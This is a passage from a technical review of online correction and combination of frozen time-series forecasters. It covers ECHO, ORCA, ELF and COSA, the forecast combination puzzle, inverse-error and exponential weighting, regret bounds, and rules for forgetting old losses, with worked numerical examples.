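The second corrector retrieves the 20 past windows most similar to the current one, along with what happened after each. A small network with about 42,000 parameters scores the 20 cases and averages their outcomes into a reference forecast. The corrector then moves the frozen forecast towards that reference by at most half of the gap. Neither the network nor the collection of past windows changes after the initial training, so this part of ECHO does not learn online.

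**Static and online correctors.** Kim and colleagues use a static corrector and an online one. The static corrector is a small neural network with a hard limit on how far it can move a forecast: 0.01 standard deviations of the series on the transformer datasets and 0.1 on other data. It suits errors that follow a stable pattern, and the limit keeps it from making forecasts much worse when the pattern changes.

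The online corrector has no such limit. It splits the frozen forecast into a trend, a seasonal cycle and a remainder, and multiplies each part by its own matrix, which is 96 by 96 for a 96-step horizon. It also multiplies a condensed version of the input window by a fourth matrix of the same size. The four matrices contain nearly all of the corrector's parameters.

In most of these methods, past losses determine how much of the correction to apply. *COSA* instead uses a learned gate to scale the correction. A linear layer computes the correction from the frozen forecast and a few statistics of recent true values. As outcomes arrive, the method jointly updates only the gate and the linear layer.

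### Whether past errors help as an input

All of these correctors use past errors as training targets. It is less clear whether a corrector should also receive the latest errors as an input, and two of the studies appear to disagree about this.

Dai and colleagues varied the inputs of ORCA's adapter on six datasets, with five foundation models and three horizons. When past errors were the only input, the MSE was 0.7% higher than the frozen forecaster's on average. With the window and the frozen forecast as inputs, it was 6.5% lower. Adding past errors to those two inputs reduced the improvement to 6.1%. They conclude that a corrector should learn the circumstances in which errors occur, and that recent errors alone provide little information about them.

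They also support this with two simpler correctors, though this evidence is weaker. One extrapolated past errors by exponential smoothing and raised the MSE by 126% on average. The other applied ridge regression to the window and the frozen forecast, and lowered the MSE by 2% to 6% on the four transformer datasets, where smoothing at least doubled it. On the weather data, however, ridge regression raised the MSE by 314%, compared with 79% for smoothing.

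Dai and colleagues attribute the failure on weather to the limits of a linear model in a complex system. A shortage of data seems at least as likely a cause. They first fit their ridge regression on 512 overlapping windows, with at least 550 input values and a very small penalty. ECHO's linear corrector is also a ridge regression on the window and the forecast, but its first fit uses the whole training portion of the data, and it lowered the MSE by about 10% on the same weather benchmark.

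To check whether forecast errors follow a pattern, Kim and colleagues first trained DLinear, a simple linear forecaster, on each of five datasets, froze it, and examined its errors on later data. Consecutive one-step-ahead errors were correlated on every dataset, weakly on ETTh1 (0.09) and strongly on weather (0.675).

They then tried to predict the average error over the horizon from six statistics of the input window, including its mean, its slope and the size of its seasonal cycle. On all five datasets, these predictions were less accurate than predicting the same value every time. They concluded that the pattern is in the sequence of errors over time, and that summaries of the window do not capture it.

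#### The ceiling test

Some published designs condense the situation into a short list of numbers, which is then used to adjust the corrector's internal values. In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues tested how much a corrector could gain from such a summary under ideal conditions. They used eight numbers, chosen separately for each forecast by looking at the true outcome, which no real system could do. They decided beforehand to abandon the approach unless it lowered the MSE by more than 5% on at least two of the five datasets.

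After 50 optimization steps per forecast, the largest gain was 3.76%, on ETTh1, and the gains on the other four datasets were below 1%. These figures are not a true upper limit, because the search had not finished. After 2,000 steps, the gain on ETTh1 was 22%, and the gains on two other datasets exceeded 5%. Kim and colleagues reply that those gains required extreme values, chosen with knowledge of the outcome, which is a fair reason to doubt that a real system could achieve them.

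#### How far the findings agree

The two studies are mostly compatible because they tested different things. One used six statistics, which discard most of the information in a window of several hundred values, and the average error over the horizon, which can be zero even when a forecast puts the evening peak two hours late. ORCA's adapter uses the full window and predicts a separate error for every step.

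The frozen forecasters also differed. DLinear is a linear model trained on the same dataset, so it already captures most of what a linear function of the window could predict. The foundation models in Dai and colleagues' experiments had no such training, which left more for a linear corrector to learn.

Kim and colleagues say that their result does not apply to correctors that use the window directly. They describe their corrector as reading the sequence of errors, but the errors serve as its training targets. Its inputs are the frozen forecast and the window, as in ORCA.

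Delay also limits how useful past errors are as an input. With a horizon of 96 steps, the most recent forecast with a complete set of errors is 96 steps old. Even if errors are correlated from one step to the next, that correlation may fade long before 96 steps have passed.

When a bias persists, past errors alone can be enough to correct it. Kim and colleagues tested a correction that adds the average of the last 200 available errors at the same step of the horizon. It made the forecast worse for all 28 combinations of benchmark dataset and frozen forecaster, by 18% on average. But on the grid operators' load forecasts, it improved six of the seven zones and lowered the MSE by 18% on average, though it raised Denmark's by 23%.

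The length of the averaging period may explain part of this contrast. The load forecasts come once a day, so 200 errors cover more than six months, which is long enough to reveal that an operator's forecast for 18:00 is usually too low. On most of the benchmarks, a new forecast comes at every time step, so 200 errors cover between 33 hours and about eight days. An average over such a short period mostly reflects temporary deviations, which may be gone by the time the correction takes effect.

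## Estimating the best weight, and why equal weights often win

The formula for the best weight depends on each forecaster's typical error and the correlation between the two errors, none of which is known in advance. The classical approach estimates these values from past errors and treats the estimates as exact. Studies since the 1980s have repeatedly found that a plain average, which requires no estimates, does as well or better.

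### Two ways to estimate the weight

Bates and Granger's simplest rule takes each forecaster's MSE over a recent window and weights the forecasters in inverse proportion to it. With two forecasters, the weight on the frozen one is

*w* = MSE₂ / (MSE₁ + MSE₂).

For the example with *s*₁ = 1 and *s*₂ = 1.2, this gives 1.44 / 2.44, or 0.59. The rule is the best-weight formula with the correlation set to zero. The correlation in the example is actually 0.5, which makes the best weight 0.68, so the rule gives the better forecaster too little weight. This raises the combined MSE only slightly, from 0.87 to 0.88.

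Bates and Granger also proposed versions that estimate the correlation, discount older errors, or blend each new weight with the previous one. Wang and colleagues report that in large follow-up studies, versions that ignored correlation did better than those that tried to account for it.

In 1984, Granger and Ramanathan turned the problem into a regression of past outcomes on past forecasts. If the weights must sum to one, the regression is

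true value − online = *w* × (frozen − online) + remaining error,

so *w* is the slope of a line that relates the online learner's error to the gap between the forecasts. This reproduces the best-weight formula, with estimates in place of the true values. Granger and Ramanathan preferred a looser version, with a constant term and weights that can sum to anything. The constant can remove a bias that both forecasters share, which no convex combination can do. But the looser version has three numbers to estimate instead of one, and if the two forecasts are nearly the same, the data say little about how to divide the weight between them.

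### The forecast combination puzzle

Stock and Watson named the puzzle in 2004, after forecasting output growth in seven developed countries. They found that the plain average and other methods that barely adapt to the data were among the best. In the M4 forecasting competition, an equal-weight combination came third on the yearly series, against far more elaborate entries.

Some of this record may reflect what researchers choose to publish. In *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, Qian, Rolling and colleagues (2015) suspect that people say little about the plain average when it does badly. They also note that many studies discard poor forecasters before the comparison. If the remaining forecasters are about equally good, equal weights are hard to improve on.

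### The cost of a noisy weight

The main explanation is that the estimated weight is itself uncertain. The combined forecast can be written as

combined = online + *w* × (frozen − online).

If the estimated weight is too high by 0.1, the combined forecast moves by a tenth of the gap between the two forecasts. Suppose that these mistakes average out to zero and have nothing to do with the forecasts or their errors. Squaring the combined error and averaging then leaves one additional term:

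extra MSE = var(estimated weight) × var(frozen − online).

In the example, the variance of the gap is 1.24, so a fixed weight raises the MSE above its minimum by 1.24 times the squared distance from the best weight, 0.68. Equal weights are 0.18 away, so they raise the MSE by 1.24 × 0.18², or about 0.04, from 0.87 to 0.91.

The two losses are equal when the standard error of the estimated weight is also 0.18. So **an estimated weight does worse than the plain average when its standard error is larger than the distance between the best weight and one half.** If the standard error exceeds 0.32, the distance from 0.68 to 1, the combination is worse than the frozen forecaster alone. Claeskens and colleagues warn of this possibility, writing that "optimal" weights need not improve even on the original forecasts.

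They also show that the combination can be biased even when neither forecast is, if the estimated weight is related to the gap between the forecasts. For example, if the weight on the frozen forecaster tends to be higher when its forecast is above the online one, the combined forecast will be too high on average.

### How many past errors are enough

For the regression, the squared standard error of the weight is roughly the lowest possible MSE divided by the product of *n*, the number of past errors, and the variance of the gap. Multiplying this squared error by the variance of the gap gives the extra MSE, which is roughly the lowest possible MSE divided by *n*. In the example, the inverse-error weight is about half as noisy as the regression weight. The table uses these approximations and assumes that errors are normally distributed and independent from one forecast to the next.

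| Past errors *n* | Regression: standard error of *w* | Regression: combined MSE | Inverse error: standard error of *w* | Inverse error: combined MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.958 | 0.13 | 0.902 |
| 25 | 0.17 | 0.906 | 0.08 | 0.889 |
| 50 | 0.12 | 0.888 | 0.06 | 0.885 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.880 | 0.04 | 0.883 |
| 200 | 0.06 | 0.875 | 0.03 | 0.882 |

Equal weights give 0.910 in every row. The regression needs about 22 independent errors to match that, and about 70 to match the inverse-error rule, even though the inverse-error rule estimates the wrong weight. The simulations and large-sample approximation in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Smith and Wallis, 2009) also support the common advice to ignore the correlation when estimating the weight.

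Even twenty-two independent errors can be hard to get, because real forecast errors are rarely independent. With a horizon of 96 steps and a new forecast at every step, the last 200 completed forecasts contain 19,200 errors for each series, but these come from only 295 different outcomes. If the series has been unusually calm over those 295 steps, nearly all the errors will reflect that.

A longer window makes the weight less noisy, but only if the forecasters' relative accuracy stays the same. If the two forecasters in the example swap accuracies, so that the online learner is now better, the best weight on the frozen forecaster falls from 0.68 to 0.32. A system that still uses 0.68 has an MSE of 1.03, which is worse than using the online learner alone. Equal weights give an MSE of 0.91 both before and after the swap.

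With a short window, the weight would adjust to the swap sooner but be noisier the rest of the time. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that rolling windows help when the data change and do quite poorly when they don't. No window length suits both cases. Instability is a reason to combine forecasts, but it also makes the weights hard to estimate.

### When there is little to gain

Estimation error would matter less if the best weights brought large gains. Elliott worked out limits on those gains in 2011, and they are often small enough for estimation error to cancel them. For two forecasters, the most that the best weight can save over equal weights is

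(*s*₂² − *s*₁²)² / (4 × var(frozen − online)),

which is zero if the two are equally accurate, whatever their correlation. The disagreement identity gives the same answer. When the average of the two losses is the same for every weight, all that remains is to make the disagreement as large as possible, and *w*(1 − *w*) is largest at one half. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) extends this argument to a wider family of accuracy measures and to more than two forecasts.

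When equal weights are exactly right, estimating the weight can only add error. Smith and Wallis showed that the resulting loss is approximately the average squared difference between the combined forecast using the estimated weight and the one using equal weights. They considered this effect small but sufficient to explain the puzzle.

High correlation between the forecasters' errors makes the best weight harder to estimate. With 100 independent pairs of errors and two equally accurate forecasters, the standard error of the regression weight is 0.09 at a correlation of 0.5 and 0.31 at a correlation of 0.95. But estimating the weight adds only about 1% to the lowest possible MSE in both cases. Highly correlated forecasts of similar accuracy are close together, so errors in the weight have little effect on the combined forecast.

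Estimation can also produce an extreme weight. According to Kim and colleagues, Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang showed in 2023 that the variance of the estimated weight grows with the correlation *r* as 1/(1 − *r*²), so the estimate is noisiest at the high correlations where the best weight can turn negative. Restricting the weight to between 0 and 1 adds a small bias but removes much of the variance, which is an argument for convex combinations.

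Kim and colleagues checked this on 415 runs of their own combinations, comparing the weights on their two correctors with the best weights in hindsight. In half of the runs, the weight differed from the best one by more than 0.2, which raised the combined error variance by a median of 1.2%. In the most extreme run, where the errors had a correlation of 0.968, the weight used and the best weight differed by a factor of 30, while their losses differed by 0.09%.

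### Other explanations

Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023) argue in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* that part of the puzzle lies in how researchers test for a difference in accuracy between estimated and equal weights. Researchers usually fit each model separately and then estimate the weights. The paper shows that standard tests on such combinations often miss real differences. In one simulation, the best weight was 0.25 rather than 0.5, but with fewer than 1,000 observations the test detected the advantage over equal weights less than half the time.

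This explains why studies so often find no significant improvement over the plain average, but not why the plain average sometimes has the lower error. Frazier and colleagues propose fitting the models and the weights in a single step, which removed the puzzle in their example of daily stock returns. With a frozen forecaster, only the online learner, of the two models, could be fitted to reduce the combined error.

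Shared errors are another reason equal weights often win. Lee and Seregina (2021), in *Learning from Forecast Errors*, give the example of professional forecasters surveyed by the European Central Bank, who tend to overstate or understate growth together. Much of each forecaster's record then reflects the common error, so it is hard to tell from the record who is better. When Lee and Seregina separated the common errors from the individual ones before estimating the weights, their combination beat equal weights on macroeconomic data.

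Qian and colleagues add that there are two reasons to combine forecasters. Sometimes a mixture can beat every forecaster in it, and the aim is to find the best mixture. In other cases one forecaster is already about as good as any mixture could be, and the aim is only to identify that forecaster, which takes much less data. If a method searches for the best mixture when mixing offers no gain, it takes on the harder estimation problem without any benefit and may do worse than the plain average.

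But the plain average can also do badly in that situation. In one of their examples, one forecaster knows the variable that drives the series, while the other always predicts the historical mean. The plain average captures only half of each predictable swing, which adds a quarter of those swings' variance to its MSE. More data does not help, because the weights never change.

### Comparisons on real forecasts

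Kim and colleagues compared several rules for weighting three forecasters: the frozen one, their static corrector and their online corrector. Their own rule is exponential weighting, which multiplies each weight by a factor that gets smaller as the forecaster's latest loss grows. With equal weights, the MSE fell in 24 of the 28 pairings of a benchmark dataset with a frozen forecaster, and the average change over all 28 was a 1.5% reduction. In the worst pairing, exchange rates with PatchTST, the MSE rose by 9.1%. Equal weights gave the online corrector a third of the total weight, and used alone it raised the MSE in that pairing by 65%.

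The next table covers only completed forecasts, so its figures differ slightly from these. All changes are in MSE relative to the frozen forecaster.

| Rule | Benchmarks: mean | Benchmarks: worst | Benchmarks: improved | Load: mean | Load: worst | Load: improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | −1.4% | +9.7% | 24 of 28 | −8.2% | +6.0% | 4 of 7 |
| Inverse error, last 100 forecasts | −2.2% | +3.8% | 24 of 28 | −10.9% | +2.5% | 4 of 7 |
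| Inverse error, all past forecasts | −2.4% | +2.8% | 26 of 28 | −10.9% | +3.5% | 4 of 7 |
| Exponential weighting | −4.0% | +0.2% | 23 of 28 | −13.7% | −0.1% | 7 of 7 |
| Best fixed weights in hindsight | −4.7% | −0.3% | 28 of 28 | −14.5% | −0.4% | 7 of 7 |

The inverse-error rule improved on equal weights, but its weights stayed close to a third each in almost every run. The weights depend on the ratio of the errors, and a corrector that inherits most of the frozen forecaster's error will rarely have a very different MSE. On ETTm2, a dataset of 15-minute transformer readings, the online corrector's MSE was 7.6% lower than that of DLinear, the frozen linear forecaster. Inverse-error weights computed from the overall MSEs would give the corrector about 35%, barely above an equal share, while exponential weighting gave it 98.6% on average. One known remedy is to raise the MSEs to a higher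 power before inverting them, which shifts more weight to the best forecaster.

The window length had a modest effect. On the benchmarks, using all past forecasts did slightly better than using the last 100, but the shorter window had the smaller worst case on the load data.

Kim and colleagues chose the weights in the last row knowing the outcomes, so no real system could use them. These weights beat exponential weighting by a median of 0.8 percentage points, which is the most that any fixed weights could have added in a typical case. Most of the benefit seems to have come from learning which forecaster to trust, and a fixed weight could have provided that part of the benefit if someone had known what value to give it.

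Equal weights sometimes did better than exponential weighting. On the load forecasts for Portugal, they cut the MSE by 3.5%, compared with 2.4%. But they raised the MSE by 6% for Denmark, whose published forecast was already the most accurate of the seven.

Lee and colleagues also tested ELF with a fixed weight of one half. Averaged over the foundation models, the fixed weight never matched the adaptive ones on any of the nine datasets at any horizon. They describe the results as poor, though the size of the difference varies a great deal:

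| MASE, averaged over foundation models | Foundation model alone | Half and half | Adaptive weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh2, 336 steps | 6.829 | 6.779 | 6.778 |
| Solar power, 30 steps | 1.080 | 1.026 | 1.025 |
| ETTm1, 30 steps | 0.925 | 0.795 | 0.759 |
| Road traffic, 96 steps | 0.840 | 0.813 | 0.781 |
| Weather, 336 steps | 2.105 | 1.763 | 1.537 |

On every dataset and at every horizon, the half-and-half average still beat the foundation models' own average score. It achieved between about half and nearly all of the adaptive weights' improvement. The large gap on weather is probably due to TimesFM, which had a MASE of 3.08 there while the other four models scored between 1.6 and 2.1. The fixed weighting still gave TimesFM's forecast half the weight in its average.

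When the forecasters are more alike, the choice of rule matters less. In a study of French electricity load, de Vilmarest, Dumas and Thorey (2026), in *Combining Weather Forecast Aggregation and State-Space Models for Adaptive Probabilistic Electricity Load*, ran the same load model on three different weather forecasts and averaged the results. The errors for forecasts 24 hours ahead are root mean squared errors, in megawatts:

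| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Best single weather forecast | 1112 | 1000 |
| Equal weights | 1097 | 957 |
| Fixed weights, chosen on 2021–2022 data | 1085 | 961 |
| Weights updated from past errors | 1090 | 958 |
| Weights that depend on temperature | 1082 | 960 |

De Vilmarest and colleagues chose the fixed weights because they slightly reduced the error and added little complexity. The improvement is visible only in 2023, when one of the three weather inputs was clearly worse than the other two. In 2024, the plain average had the lowest error. At horizons of a few hours, one weather provider was much better than the rest, and the fixed weights gave it more weight.

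### When to use equal weights

Equal weights are the right choice when the forecasters are about equally accurate, the record of past errors is short, and no forecaster is likely to fail badly. The French weather inputs come close to meeting these conditions. A frozen forecaster paired with a new online learner often doesn't, because the learner may be far worse at first and far better later.

For a corrector, equal weights mean applying half of the correction. This beats the frozen forecaster alone only if the best weight on the frozen forecaster is below 0.75. If the best weight is 0.9, a user with no reliable record of past errors would do better to leave the frozen forecast unchanged. Like equal weights, keeping all the weight on the frozen forecaster requires no estimation, and it may be the more natural default for a forecast that people already rely on.

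A compromise is to move the estimated weight partway towards one half. In the example, if the standard error is 0.18, both the estimated weight and equal weights give an MSE of 0.91, while a weight halfway between them gives 0.89. The ideal distance depends on the unknown best weight, so in practice it is a guess. Qian and colleagues avoid that guess by treating the plain average as one more forecaster in the combination. The lower its past errors, the more weight it gets.

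## Weights that follow past losses

Inverse-error weights depend on the ratio of two errors, so a forecaster that is always 5% better never gets much more than half of the weight. Exponential weighting adds up the differences between losses, so a small, persistent advantage eventually gives the better forecaster nearly all of the weight. Most systems that pair a frozen forecaster with an online learner use some version of exponential weighting, and the versions differ mainly in how quickly they reduce the influence of older losses.

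### Exponential weighting

The theory divides time into rounds. In each round, every expert makes a forecast, and the system outputs the weighted average of these forecasts. Once the true values arrive, each expert incurs a loss, such as its squared error.

The simplest way to use these losses would be to put all the weight on the expert with the lowest total so far. But when two experts are nearly level, the weight would jump from one to the other with every small change in the lead. A penalty on lopsided weights prevents this. If the frozen forecaster's total loss is *L*₁ and the online learner's is *L*₂, choose the weight *w* on the frozen forecaster that minimizes

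*w* *L*₁ + (1 − *w*) *L*₂ + (1/*η*) × [*w* ln *w* + (1 − *w*) ln(1 − *w*)].

The first two terms pull the weight towards the leader, and the bracket pulls it towards one half. The learning rate *η* controls the balance: the higher it is, the less the bracket matters. Setting the slope to zero gives

*w* = 1 / (1 + exp(*η*(*L*₁ − *L*₂))).

To update the weights, the system can multiply each expert's current weight by exp(−*η* × latest loss) and rescale the weights to sum to one. This gives the same result as recomputing them from the total losses, because each new loss only adds to an exponent. The update, also called Hedge, works for any number of experts.

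Here are three rounds with invented losses, even starting weights and a learning rate of 1:

| Round | Frozen: loss | Online: loss | Frozen: multiplier | Online: multiplier | New weight on frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.819 | 0.449 | 0.646 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.607 | 0.741 | 0.599 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.407 | 0.905 | 0.401 |

In round 1, the weights of 0.5 become 0.409 and 0.225. Dividing the first by their sum, 0.634, gives 0.646. After round 3, the total losses are 1.6 and 1.2, and the formula 1 / (1 + exp(0.4)) = 0.401 gives in one step the same weight as updating round by round. The order of the rounds doesn't affect this final weight, so a loss from the first round counts as much as one from the last.

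The effect of a given learning rate depends on the units of the loss. Kim and colleagues divide every squared error by the frozen forecaster's MSE on earlier held-out data, which lets them use a rate of 0.1 on every dataset. At that rate, an expert with a 7.6% lower MSE, like the online corrector on ETTm2, gains about 0.0076 in the exponent of its weight with each forecast. With only one other expert, it would have 99% of the weight after roughly 600 forecasts. Varying the learning rate over a sixfold range changed their MSE by at most 1.14%. Higher rates put more of the weight on the same expert.

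### The regret bound

Regret is the combination's total loss minus that of the best single expert in hindsight. Exponential weighting has a well-known upper bound on regret, with a short proof. Let *S* be the sum of exp(−*η* × total loss) over all *K* experts. *S* starts at *K* because every expert's total loss is initially zero.

1. After *T* rounds, *S* is at least exp(−*η* × the best expert's total loss), because the best expert alone contributes that much.
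2. Each round multiplies *S* by the weighted average of the experts' multipliers. If all losses lie between 0 and *L*_max, this average is at most exp(−*η* *m* + *η*² *L*_max² / 8), where *m* is the weighted average of that round's losses.
3. For a convex loss, such as squared or absolute error, the combination's own loss is at most *m*.

Taking logarithms and combining the three steps gives

regret ≤ (ln *K*)/*η* + *η* *T* *L*_max² / 8.

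The first term is the cost of starting without knowing which expert is best, and it is large when the weights move slowly. The second is the cost of reacting to each round's losses, and it is large when they move quickly. The two are equal at *η* = √(8 ln *K* / *T*) / *L*_max, which gives

regret ≤ *L*_max × √((*T*/2) × ln *K*).

With two experts, 1,000 rounds and losses up to 1, the limit is about 18.6, or 0.019 per round. The limit per round shrinks towards zero as the stream gets longer.

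The bound assumes nothing about how the data arise or how the experts work, so it holds however often the online learner is retrained. It requires a convex loss with a known maximum, a learning rate chosen for the number of rounds, and that each round's losses are known before the next forecast. The systems in use do not meet all of these conditions. Lee and colleagues cite the bound as a reason for exponential weighting in ELF, but ELF's loss, the MASE, has no maximum, and its learning rate is always 0.5. With losses up to 1, that rate would raise the bound over 1,000 rounds from 18.6 to about 64. In practice the losses also arrive late, which weakens the guarantee further.

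The bound can also be much tighter. Dhanuka, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out in *AdaWeather* that for some losses, the best achievable bound does not grow with the number of rounds. Squared error is one of these losses if the forecasts and outcomes stay within a known range. When that range is 0 to 1 and the learning rate is at most 0.5, the second term disappears, and the bound for two experts is then 2 ln 2, or about 1.4.

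Both versions limit how much worse the combination can be than the best single expert, but neither guarantees any gain over it. They also don't protect a short stretch. Over 20 rounds, the first bound allows an excess loss of 0.13 per round, which is larger than many of the differences the weights are supposed to detect. Even on a long stream, the entire allowed excess loss of 18.6 could occur within one bad month. Kim and colleagues therefore present their small worst-case losses as measurements, not as consequences of the theory.

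The frozen forecaster is one of the experts, so the bound also limits how far the combination's total loss can exceed the frozen forecaster's. A higher starting weight for the frozen forecaster tightens this limit. If it starts with 90% of the weight, the first term of the bound for this comparison drops from 0.69/*η* to 0.11/*η*.

### Aiming for the best mixture

Plain exponential weighting concentrates weight on the best single expert even when a mixture would be more accurate. In the earlier example, the frozen forecaster had an MSE of 1, the online learner had an MSE of 1.44, and their errors had a correlation of 0.5. The best fixed weight on the frozen forecaster was 0.68, which gave an MSE of 0.87. But the frozen forecaster's loss is lower by 0.44 per round on average, so at a learning rate of 0.1 it has about 99% of the weight after 100 rounds, and most of the 13% reduction in MSE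 from averaging is lost.

The fix is to set each expert's loss to its forecast multiplied by the gradient of the combined loss, instead of its own squared error. The gradient is the rate at which the combined loss changes as the combined forecast changes. For squared error, it is twice the combined error.

In the third hour of the invented load example, the true load was 55 GW, the frozen forecast was 57, and the online forecast was 52. A weight of 0.75 on the frozen forecast gave a combined forecast of 55.75. The combined error is 0.75, so the gradient is 2 × 0.75 = 1.5. The substitute losses are 1.5 × 57 = 85.5 for the frozen forecaster and 1.5 × 52 = 78 for the online learner. The weight moves towards the online learner because its substitute loss is smaller, even though its squared error (9) was more than twice the frozen forecaster's (4). This is the right direction because the combined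 forecast was too high, and a weight of 0.6 would have matched the true load exactly.

A regret bound against the best single expert on the gradient-based substitute losses is also a bound against the best fixed mixture on the real losses, for two reasons. First, a convex loss never falls below its tangent, so the combination's excess loss over any fixed mixture is at most the difference between their substitute losses. Second, the substitute losses are linear, so a mixture's substitute loss is the weighted average of the experts' substitute losses and cannot be lower than the best expert's.

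*Contribution of Expert Aggregation to Temperature Prediction Part II* (Pfitzner, Wintenberger and Mestre, 2026) describes this device, known as the gradient trick, in a study of temperature forecasts at the French weather service. Its drawbacks are that the best mixture is harder to match than the best expert, and that the substitute losses can have a wider range, which loosens the bound. ELF, ORCA and Kim and colleagues' combination all use the experts' own losses, so their weights move toward the best expert. Any gain from mixing comes before the weights settle on one expert, or when neither expert is clearly better.

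### Slow switching

Exponential weighting counts old losses as much as new ones, so it can take a long time to respond when the better expert changes. *OneNet* (Zhang, Wen and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with two experts over 100 rounds. Expert 1 has a loss of 0 in each of the first 50 rounds and 1 in each of the last 50, and Expert 2 has the reverse.

With a learning rate of 1, expert 1 has 95% of the weight after three rounds. By round 50 its total loss is 50 lower than expert 2's, and expert 2's weight is about 2 × 10⁻²². Each round after the switch reduces this gap by only 1, so the weights are not even again until round 100, when the example ends. Changing the learning rate does not bring them back to even any sooner, because the total losses are not equal until then. With a rate of 0.01 the weights stay close to even throughout, and the combination gains little from expert 1's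 perfect start.

How long this takes depends on the length of a round. ELF updates its weights every 200 time steps, so with hourly data, 50 rounds would last almost 14 months.

If each round's combined loss is the weighted average of the two experts' losses, the total over the 100 rounds is 50.5. Each expert's total is 50, so the regret is 0.5, well within the bound. But the best single expert is the wrong comparison here, because following expert 1 for the first 50 rounds and expert 2 for the rest would have given a total loss of zero.

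### Three ways to forget, and what they cost

A **window** uses only the losses from the last few rounds. With a window of five rounds, expert 1's lead cannot exceed 5. One round after the switch, the window contains four good rounds for expert 1 and one for expert 2. From the third round after the switch onward, expert 2 has the lower total loss.

**Smoothing** gives older losses gradually less influence. With a factor of 0.2, the new smoothed error is 0.2 times the latest error plus 0.8 times the previous smoothed error. In the example, expert 2's smoothed error falls from 1 to 0.8, 0.64, 0.51 and 0.41, while expert 1's rises from 0 to 0.2, 0.36, 0.49 and 0.59, so expert 2 first has the lower smoothed error in the fourth round.

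**Fixed-share** keeps the full history but prevents any weight from becoming negligible. After each exponential update, the rule takes a small share of every expert's weight, here 1%, and redistributes it equally among all the experts. With two experts, no weight can fall below 0.5%. Expert 2 therefore starts recovering from 0.8% instead of 2 × 10⁻²² and has most of the weight after five rounds. Herbster and Warmuth designed the rule in 1998 to compete with the best sequence of experts, such as "expert 1 until round 50, then expert 2", rather than the best single expert.

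Forgetting past losses increases the total loss when the gap between the experts stays the same. Suppose expert 2's loss is 0.1 higher than expert 1's in each of 1,000 rounds. The last column of the table gives each rule's extra loss compared with using expert 1 throughout. All four rules have a learning rate of 1, and the smoothing rule applies it to the discounted sum of past losses, which is five times the smoothed error.

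| Rule | Rounds after the switch until expert 2 leads | Total loss in the switching example | Extra loss over 1,000 steady rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain exponential weighting | more than 50 | 50.5 | 0.7 |
| Five-round window | 3 | 4.5 | 38 |
| Smoothing, factor 0.2 | 4 | 5.7 | 38 |
| Fixed-share, 1% | 5 | 6.7 | 5.6 |

In the steady case, expert 1's lead within the window never exceeds 0.5, so its weight levels off at 0.62 however long the stream runs. Smoothing ends up at the same weight. Fixed-share settles at 0.95, while plain exponential weighting approaches 1.

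A higher learning rate would make the window put more weight on the better expert in this noiseless example, but real losses fluctuate. If the difference of 0.1 is an average and the difference in a single round has a standard deviation of 0.5, a five-round window gives the worse expert more weight about a third of the time. Raising the learning rate would then make the weight swing more widely between the two experts. Plain exponential weighting can also give the worse expert more weight early on, but the chance of this falls to about 0.2% after 200 rounds.

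Pfitzner and colleagues report the same trade-off from their earlier work on French temperatures. A sliding window made the weights more responsive but the forecasts less accurate on average, so they left it out of the new study.

Another option is to restart periodically from even weights. *OneNet* includes a proof that this tightens the regret bound over short intervals, but restarting discards the long history that helps in steady periods, and someone has to choose how often to restart. With a restart every 20 rounds in the switching example, expert 1 would have built up a lead of 10 since round 40, and the weights would be even again at round 60.

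### ELF's three weights

ELF runs a slow and a fast rule side by side and learns which one to use. The slow weight is plain exponential weighting over the whole history. The fast weight applies the same formula to the last five updates, which cover 1,000 time steps. For each update, ELF also computes the loss that the combination would have had with the fast weight alone and with the slow weight alone. A third exponential weighting of these two losses gives a merging weight *β*, and the final weight on the frozen forecaster is

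*w* = *β* × fast weight + (1 − *β*) × slow weight.

Each series has its own weights. The loss at each update is the average MASE over the latest 200 forecasts, and all three rules have a learning rate of 0.5.

In the switching example, with a learning rate of 1, the merged weight favours expert 2 from the fourth round after the switch, one round later than the window alone. However, the merging step uses plain exponential weighting, so it can also be slow to switch. After 1,000 rounds of the steady example, the slow weight's total loss would be about 37 lower than the fast weight's. If expert 1 then suddenly became worse by 1 per round, the merging step would take almost 40 rounds to favour the fast weight. This matters little in ELF's published tests because they are short. ETTh1, for example, has only 84 updates.

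Lee and colleagues tested each part separately. The table shows the MASE averaged over their foundation models.

| | Slow weight only | Fast weight only | All three weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1, 336 steps | 1.292 | 1.291 | 1.291 |
| ETTm2, 30 steps | 0.779 | 0.770 | 0.770 |
| Household electricity, 96 steps | 0.998 | 1.008 | 0.997 |
| Road traffic, 96 steps | 0.787 | 0.788 | 0.781 |

On seven of the nine datasets, the fast weight alone matched the full design to within 0.002. The merged weight beat the fast weight more clearly on household electricity and road traffic, the two datasets with the most series, but even there it improved on the better of the two simple rules by less than 1%.

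The differences may be small partly because the fast weight rarely moves far. On ETTh1 at a horizon of 96, the foundation model TTM had a MASE of 1.081, and ELF's linear model alone had 1.113. If that gap of 0.032 held in every update, the fast weight on TTM would be 0.52, and the slow weight would reach only 0.79 by the end. The fast weight would reach 0.75 only if the two MASEs differed by 0.44 for five updates in a row. The gap is sometimes larger for individual series, but these figures help explain why a fixed weight of one half was often nearly as good.

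### ORCA, ECHO and OneNet

ORCA, from Dai and colleagues, smooths the absolute errors of the frozen and the corrected forecast with a factor of 0.2, separately for each series. Its weight on the corrected forecast is

exp(−*ε*₂/*τ*) / (exp(−*ε*₁/*τ*) + exp(−*ε*₂/*τ*)),

where *ε*₁ and *ε*₂ are the smoothed errors of the frozen and corrected forecasts and *τ* = 0.1 is the "temperature". Dai and colleagues explain the formula through the Boltzmann distribution of physics, with errors in place of energies. It is also exponential weighting with a learning rate of 0.2/0.1 = 2, where each loss counts 20% less with every round that passes.

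This weighting contributed a moderate part of ORCA's gain. When Dai and colleagues removed it, the average reduction in MSE fell from 6.51% to 5.23%. They also tried a hard switch to whichever forecast had the lower smoothed error, but this reduced MSE by only 3.80%, less than with no weighting. A hard switch changes forecasts completely whenever a small, noisy change in the errors reverses which is lower. It also uses only one forecast at a time, so the errors of the two forecasts can't cancel.

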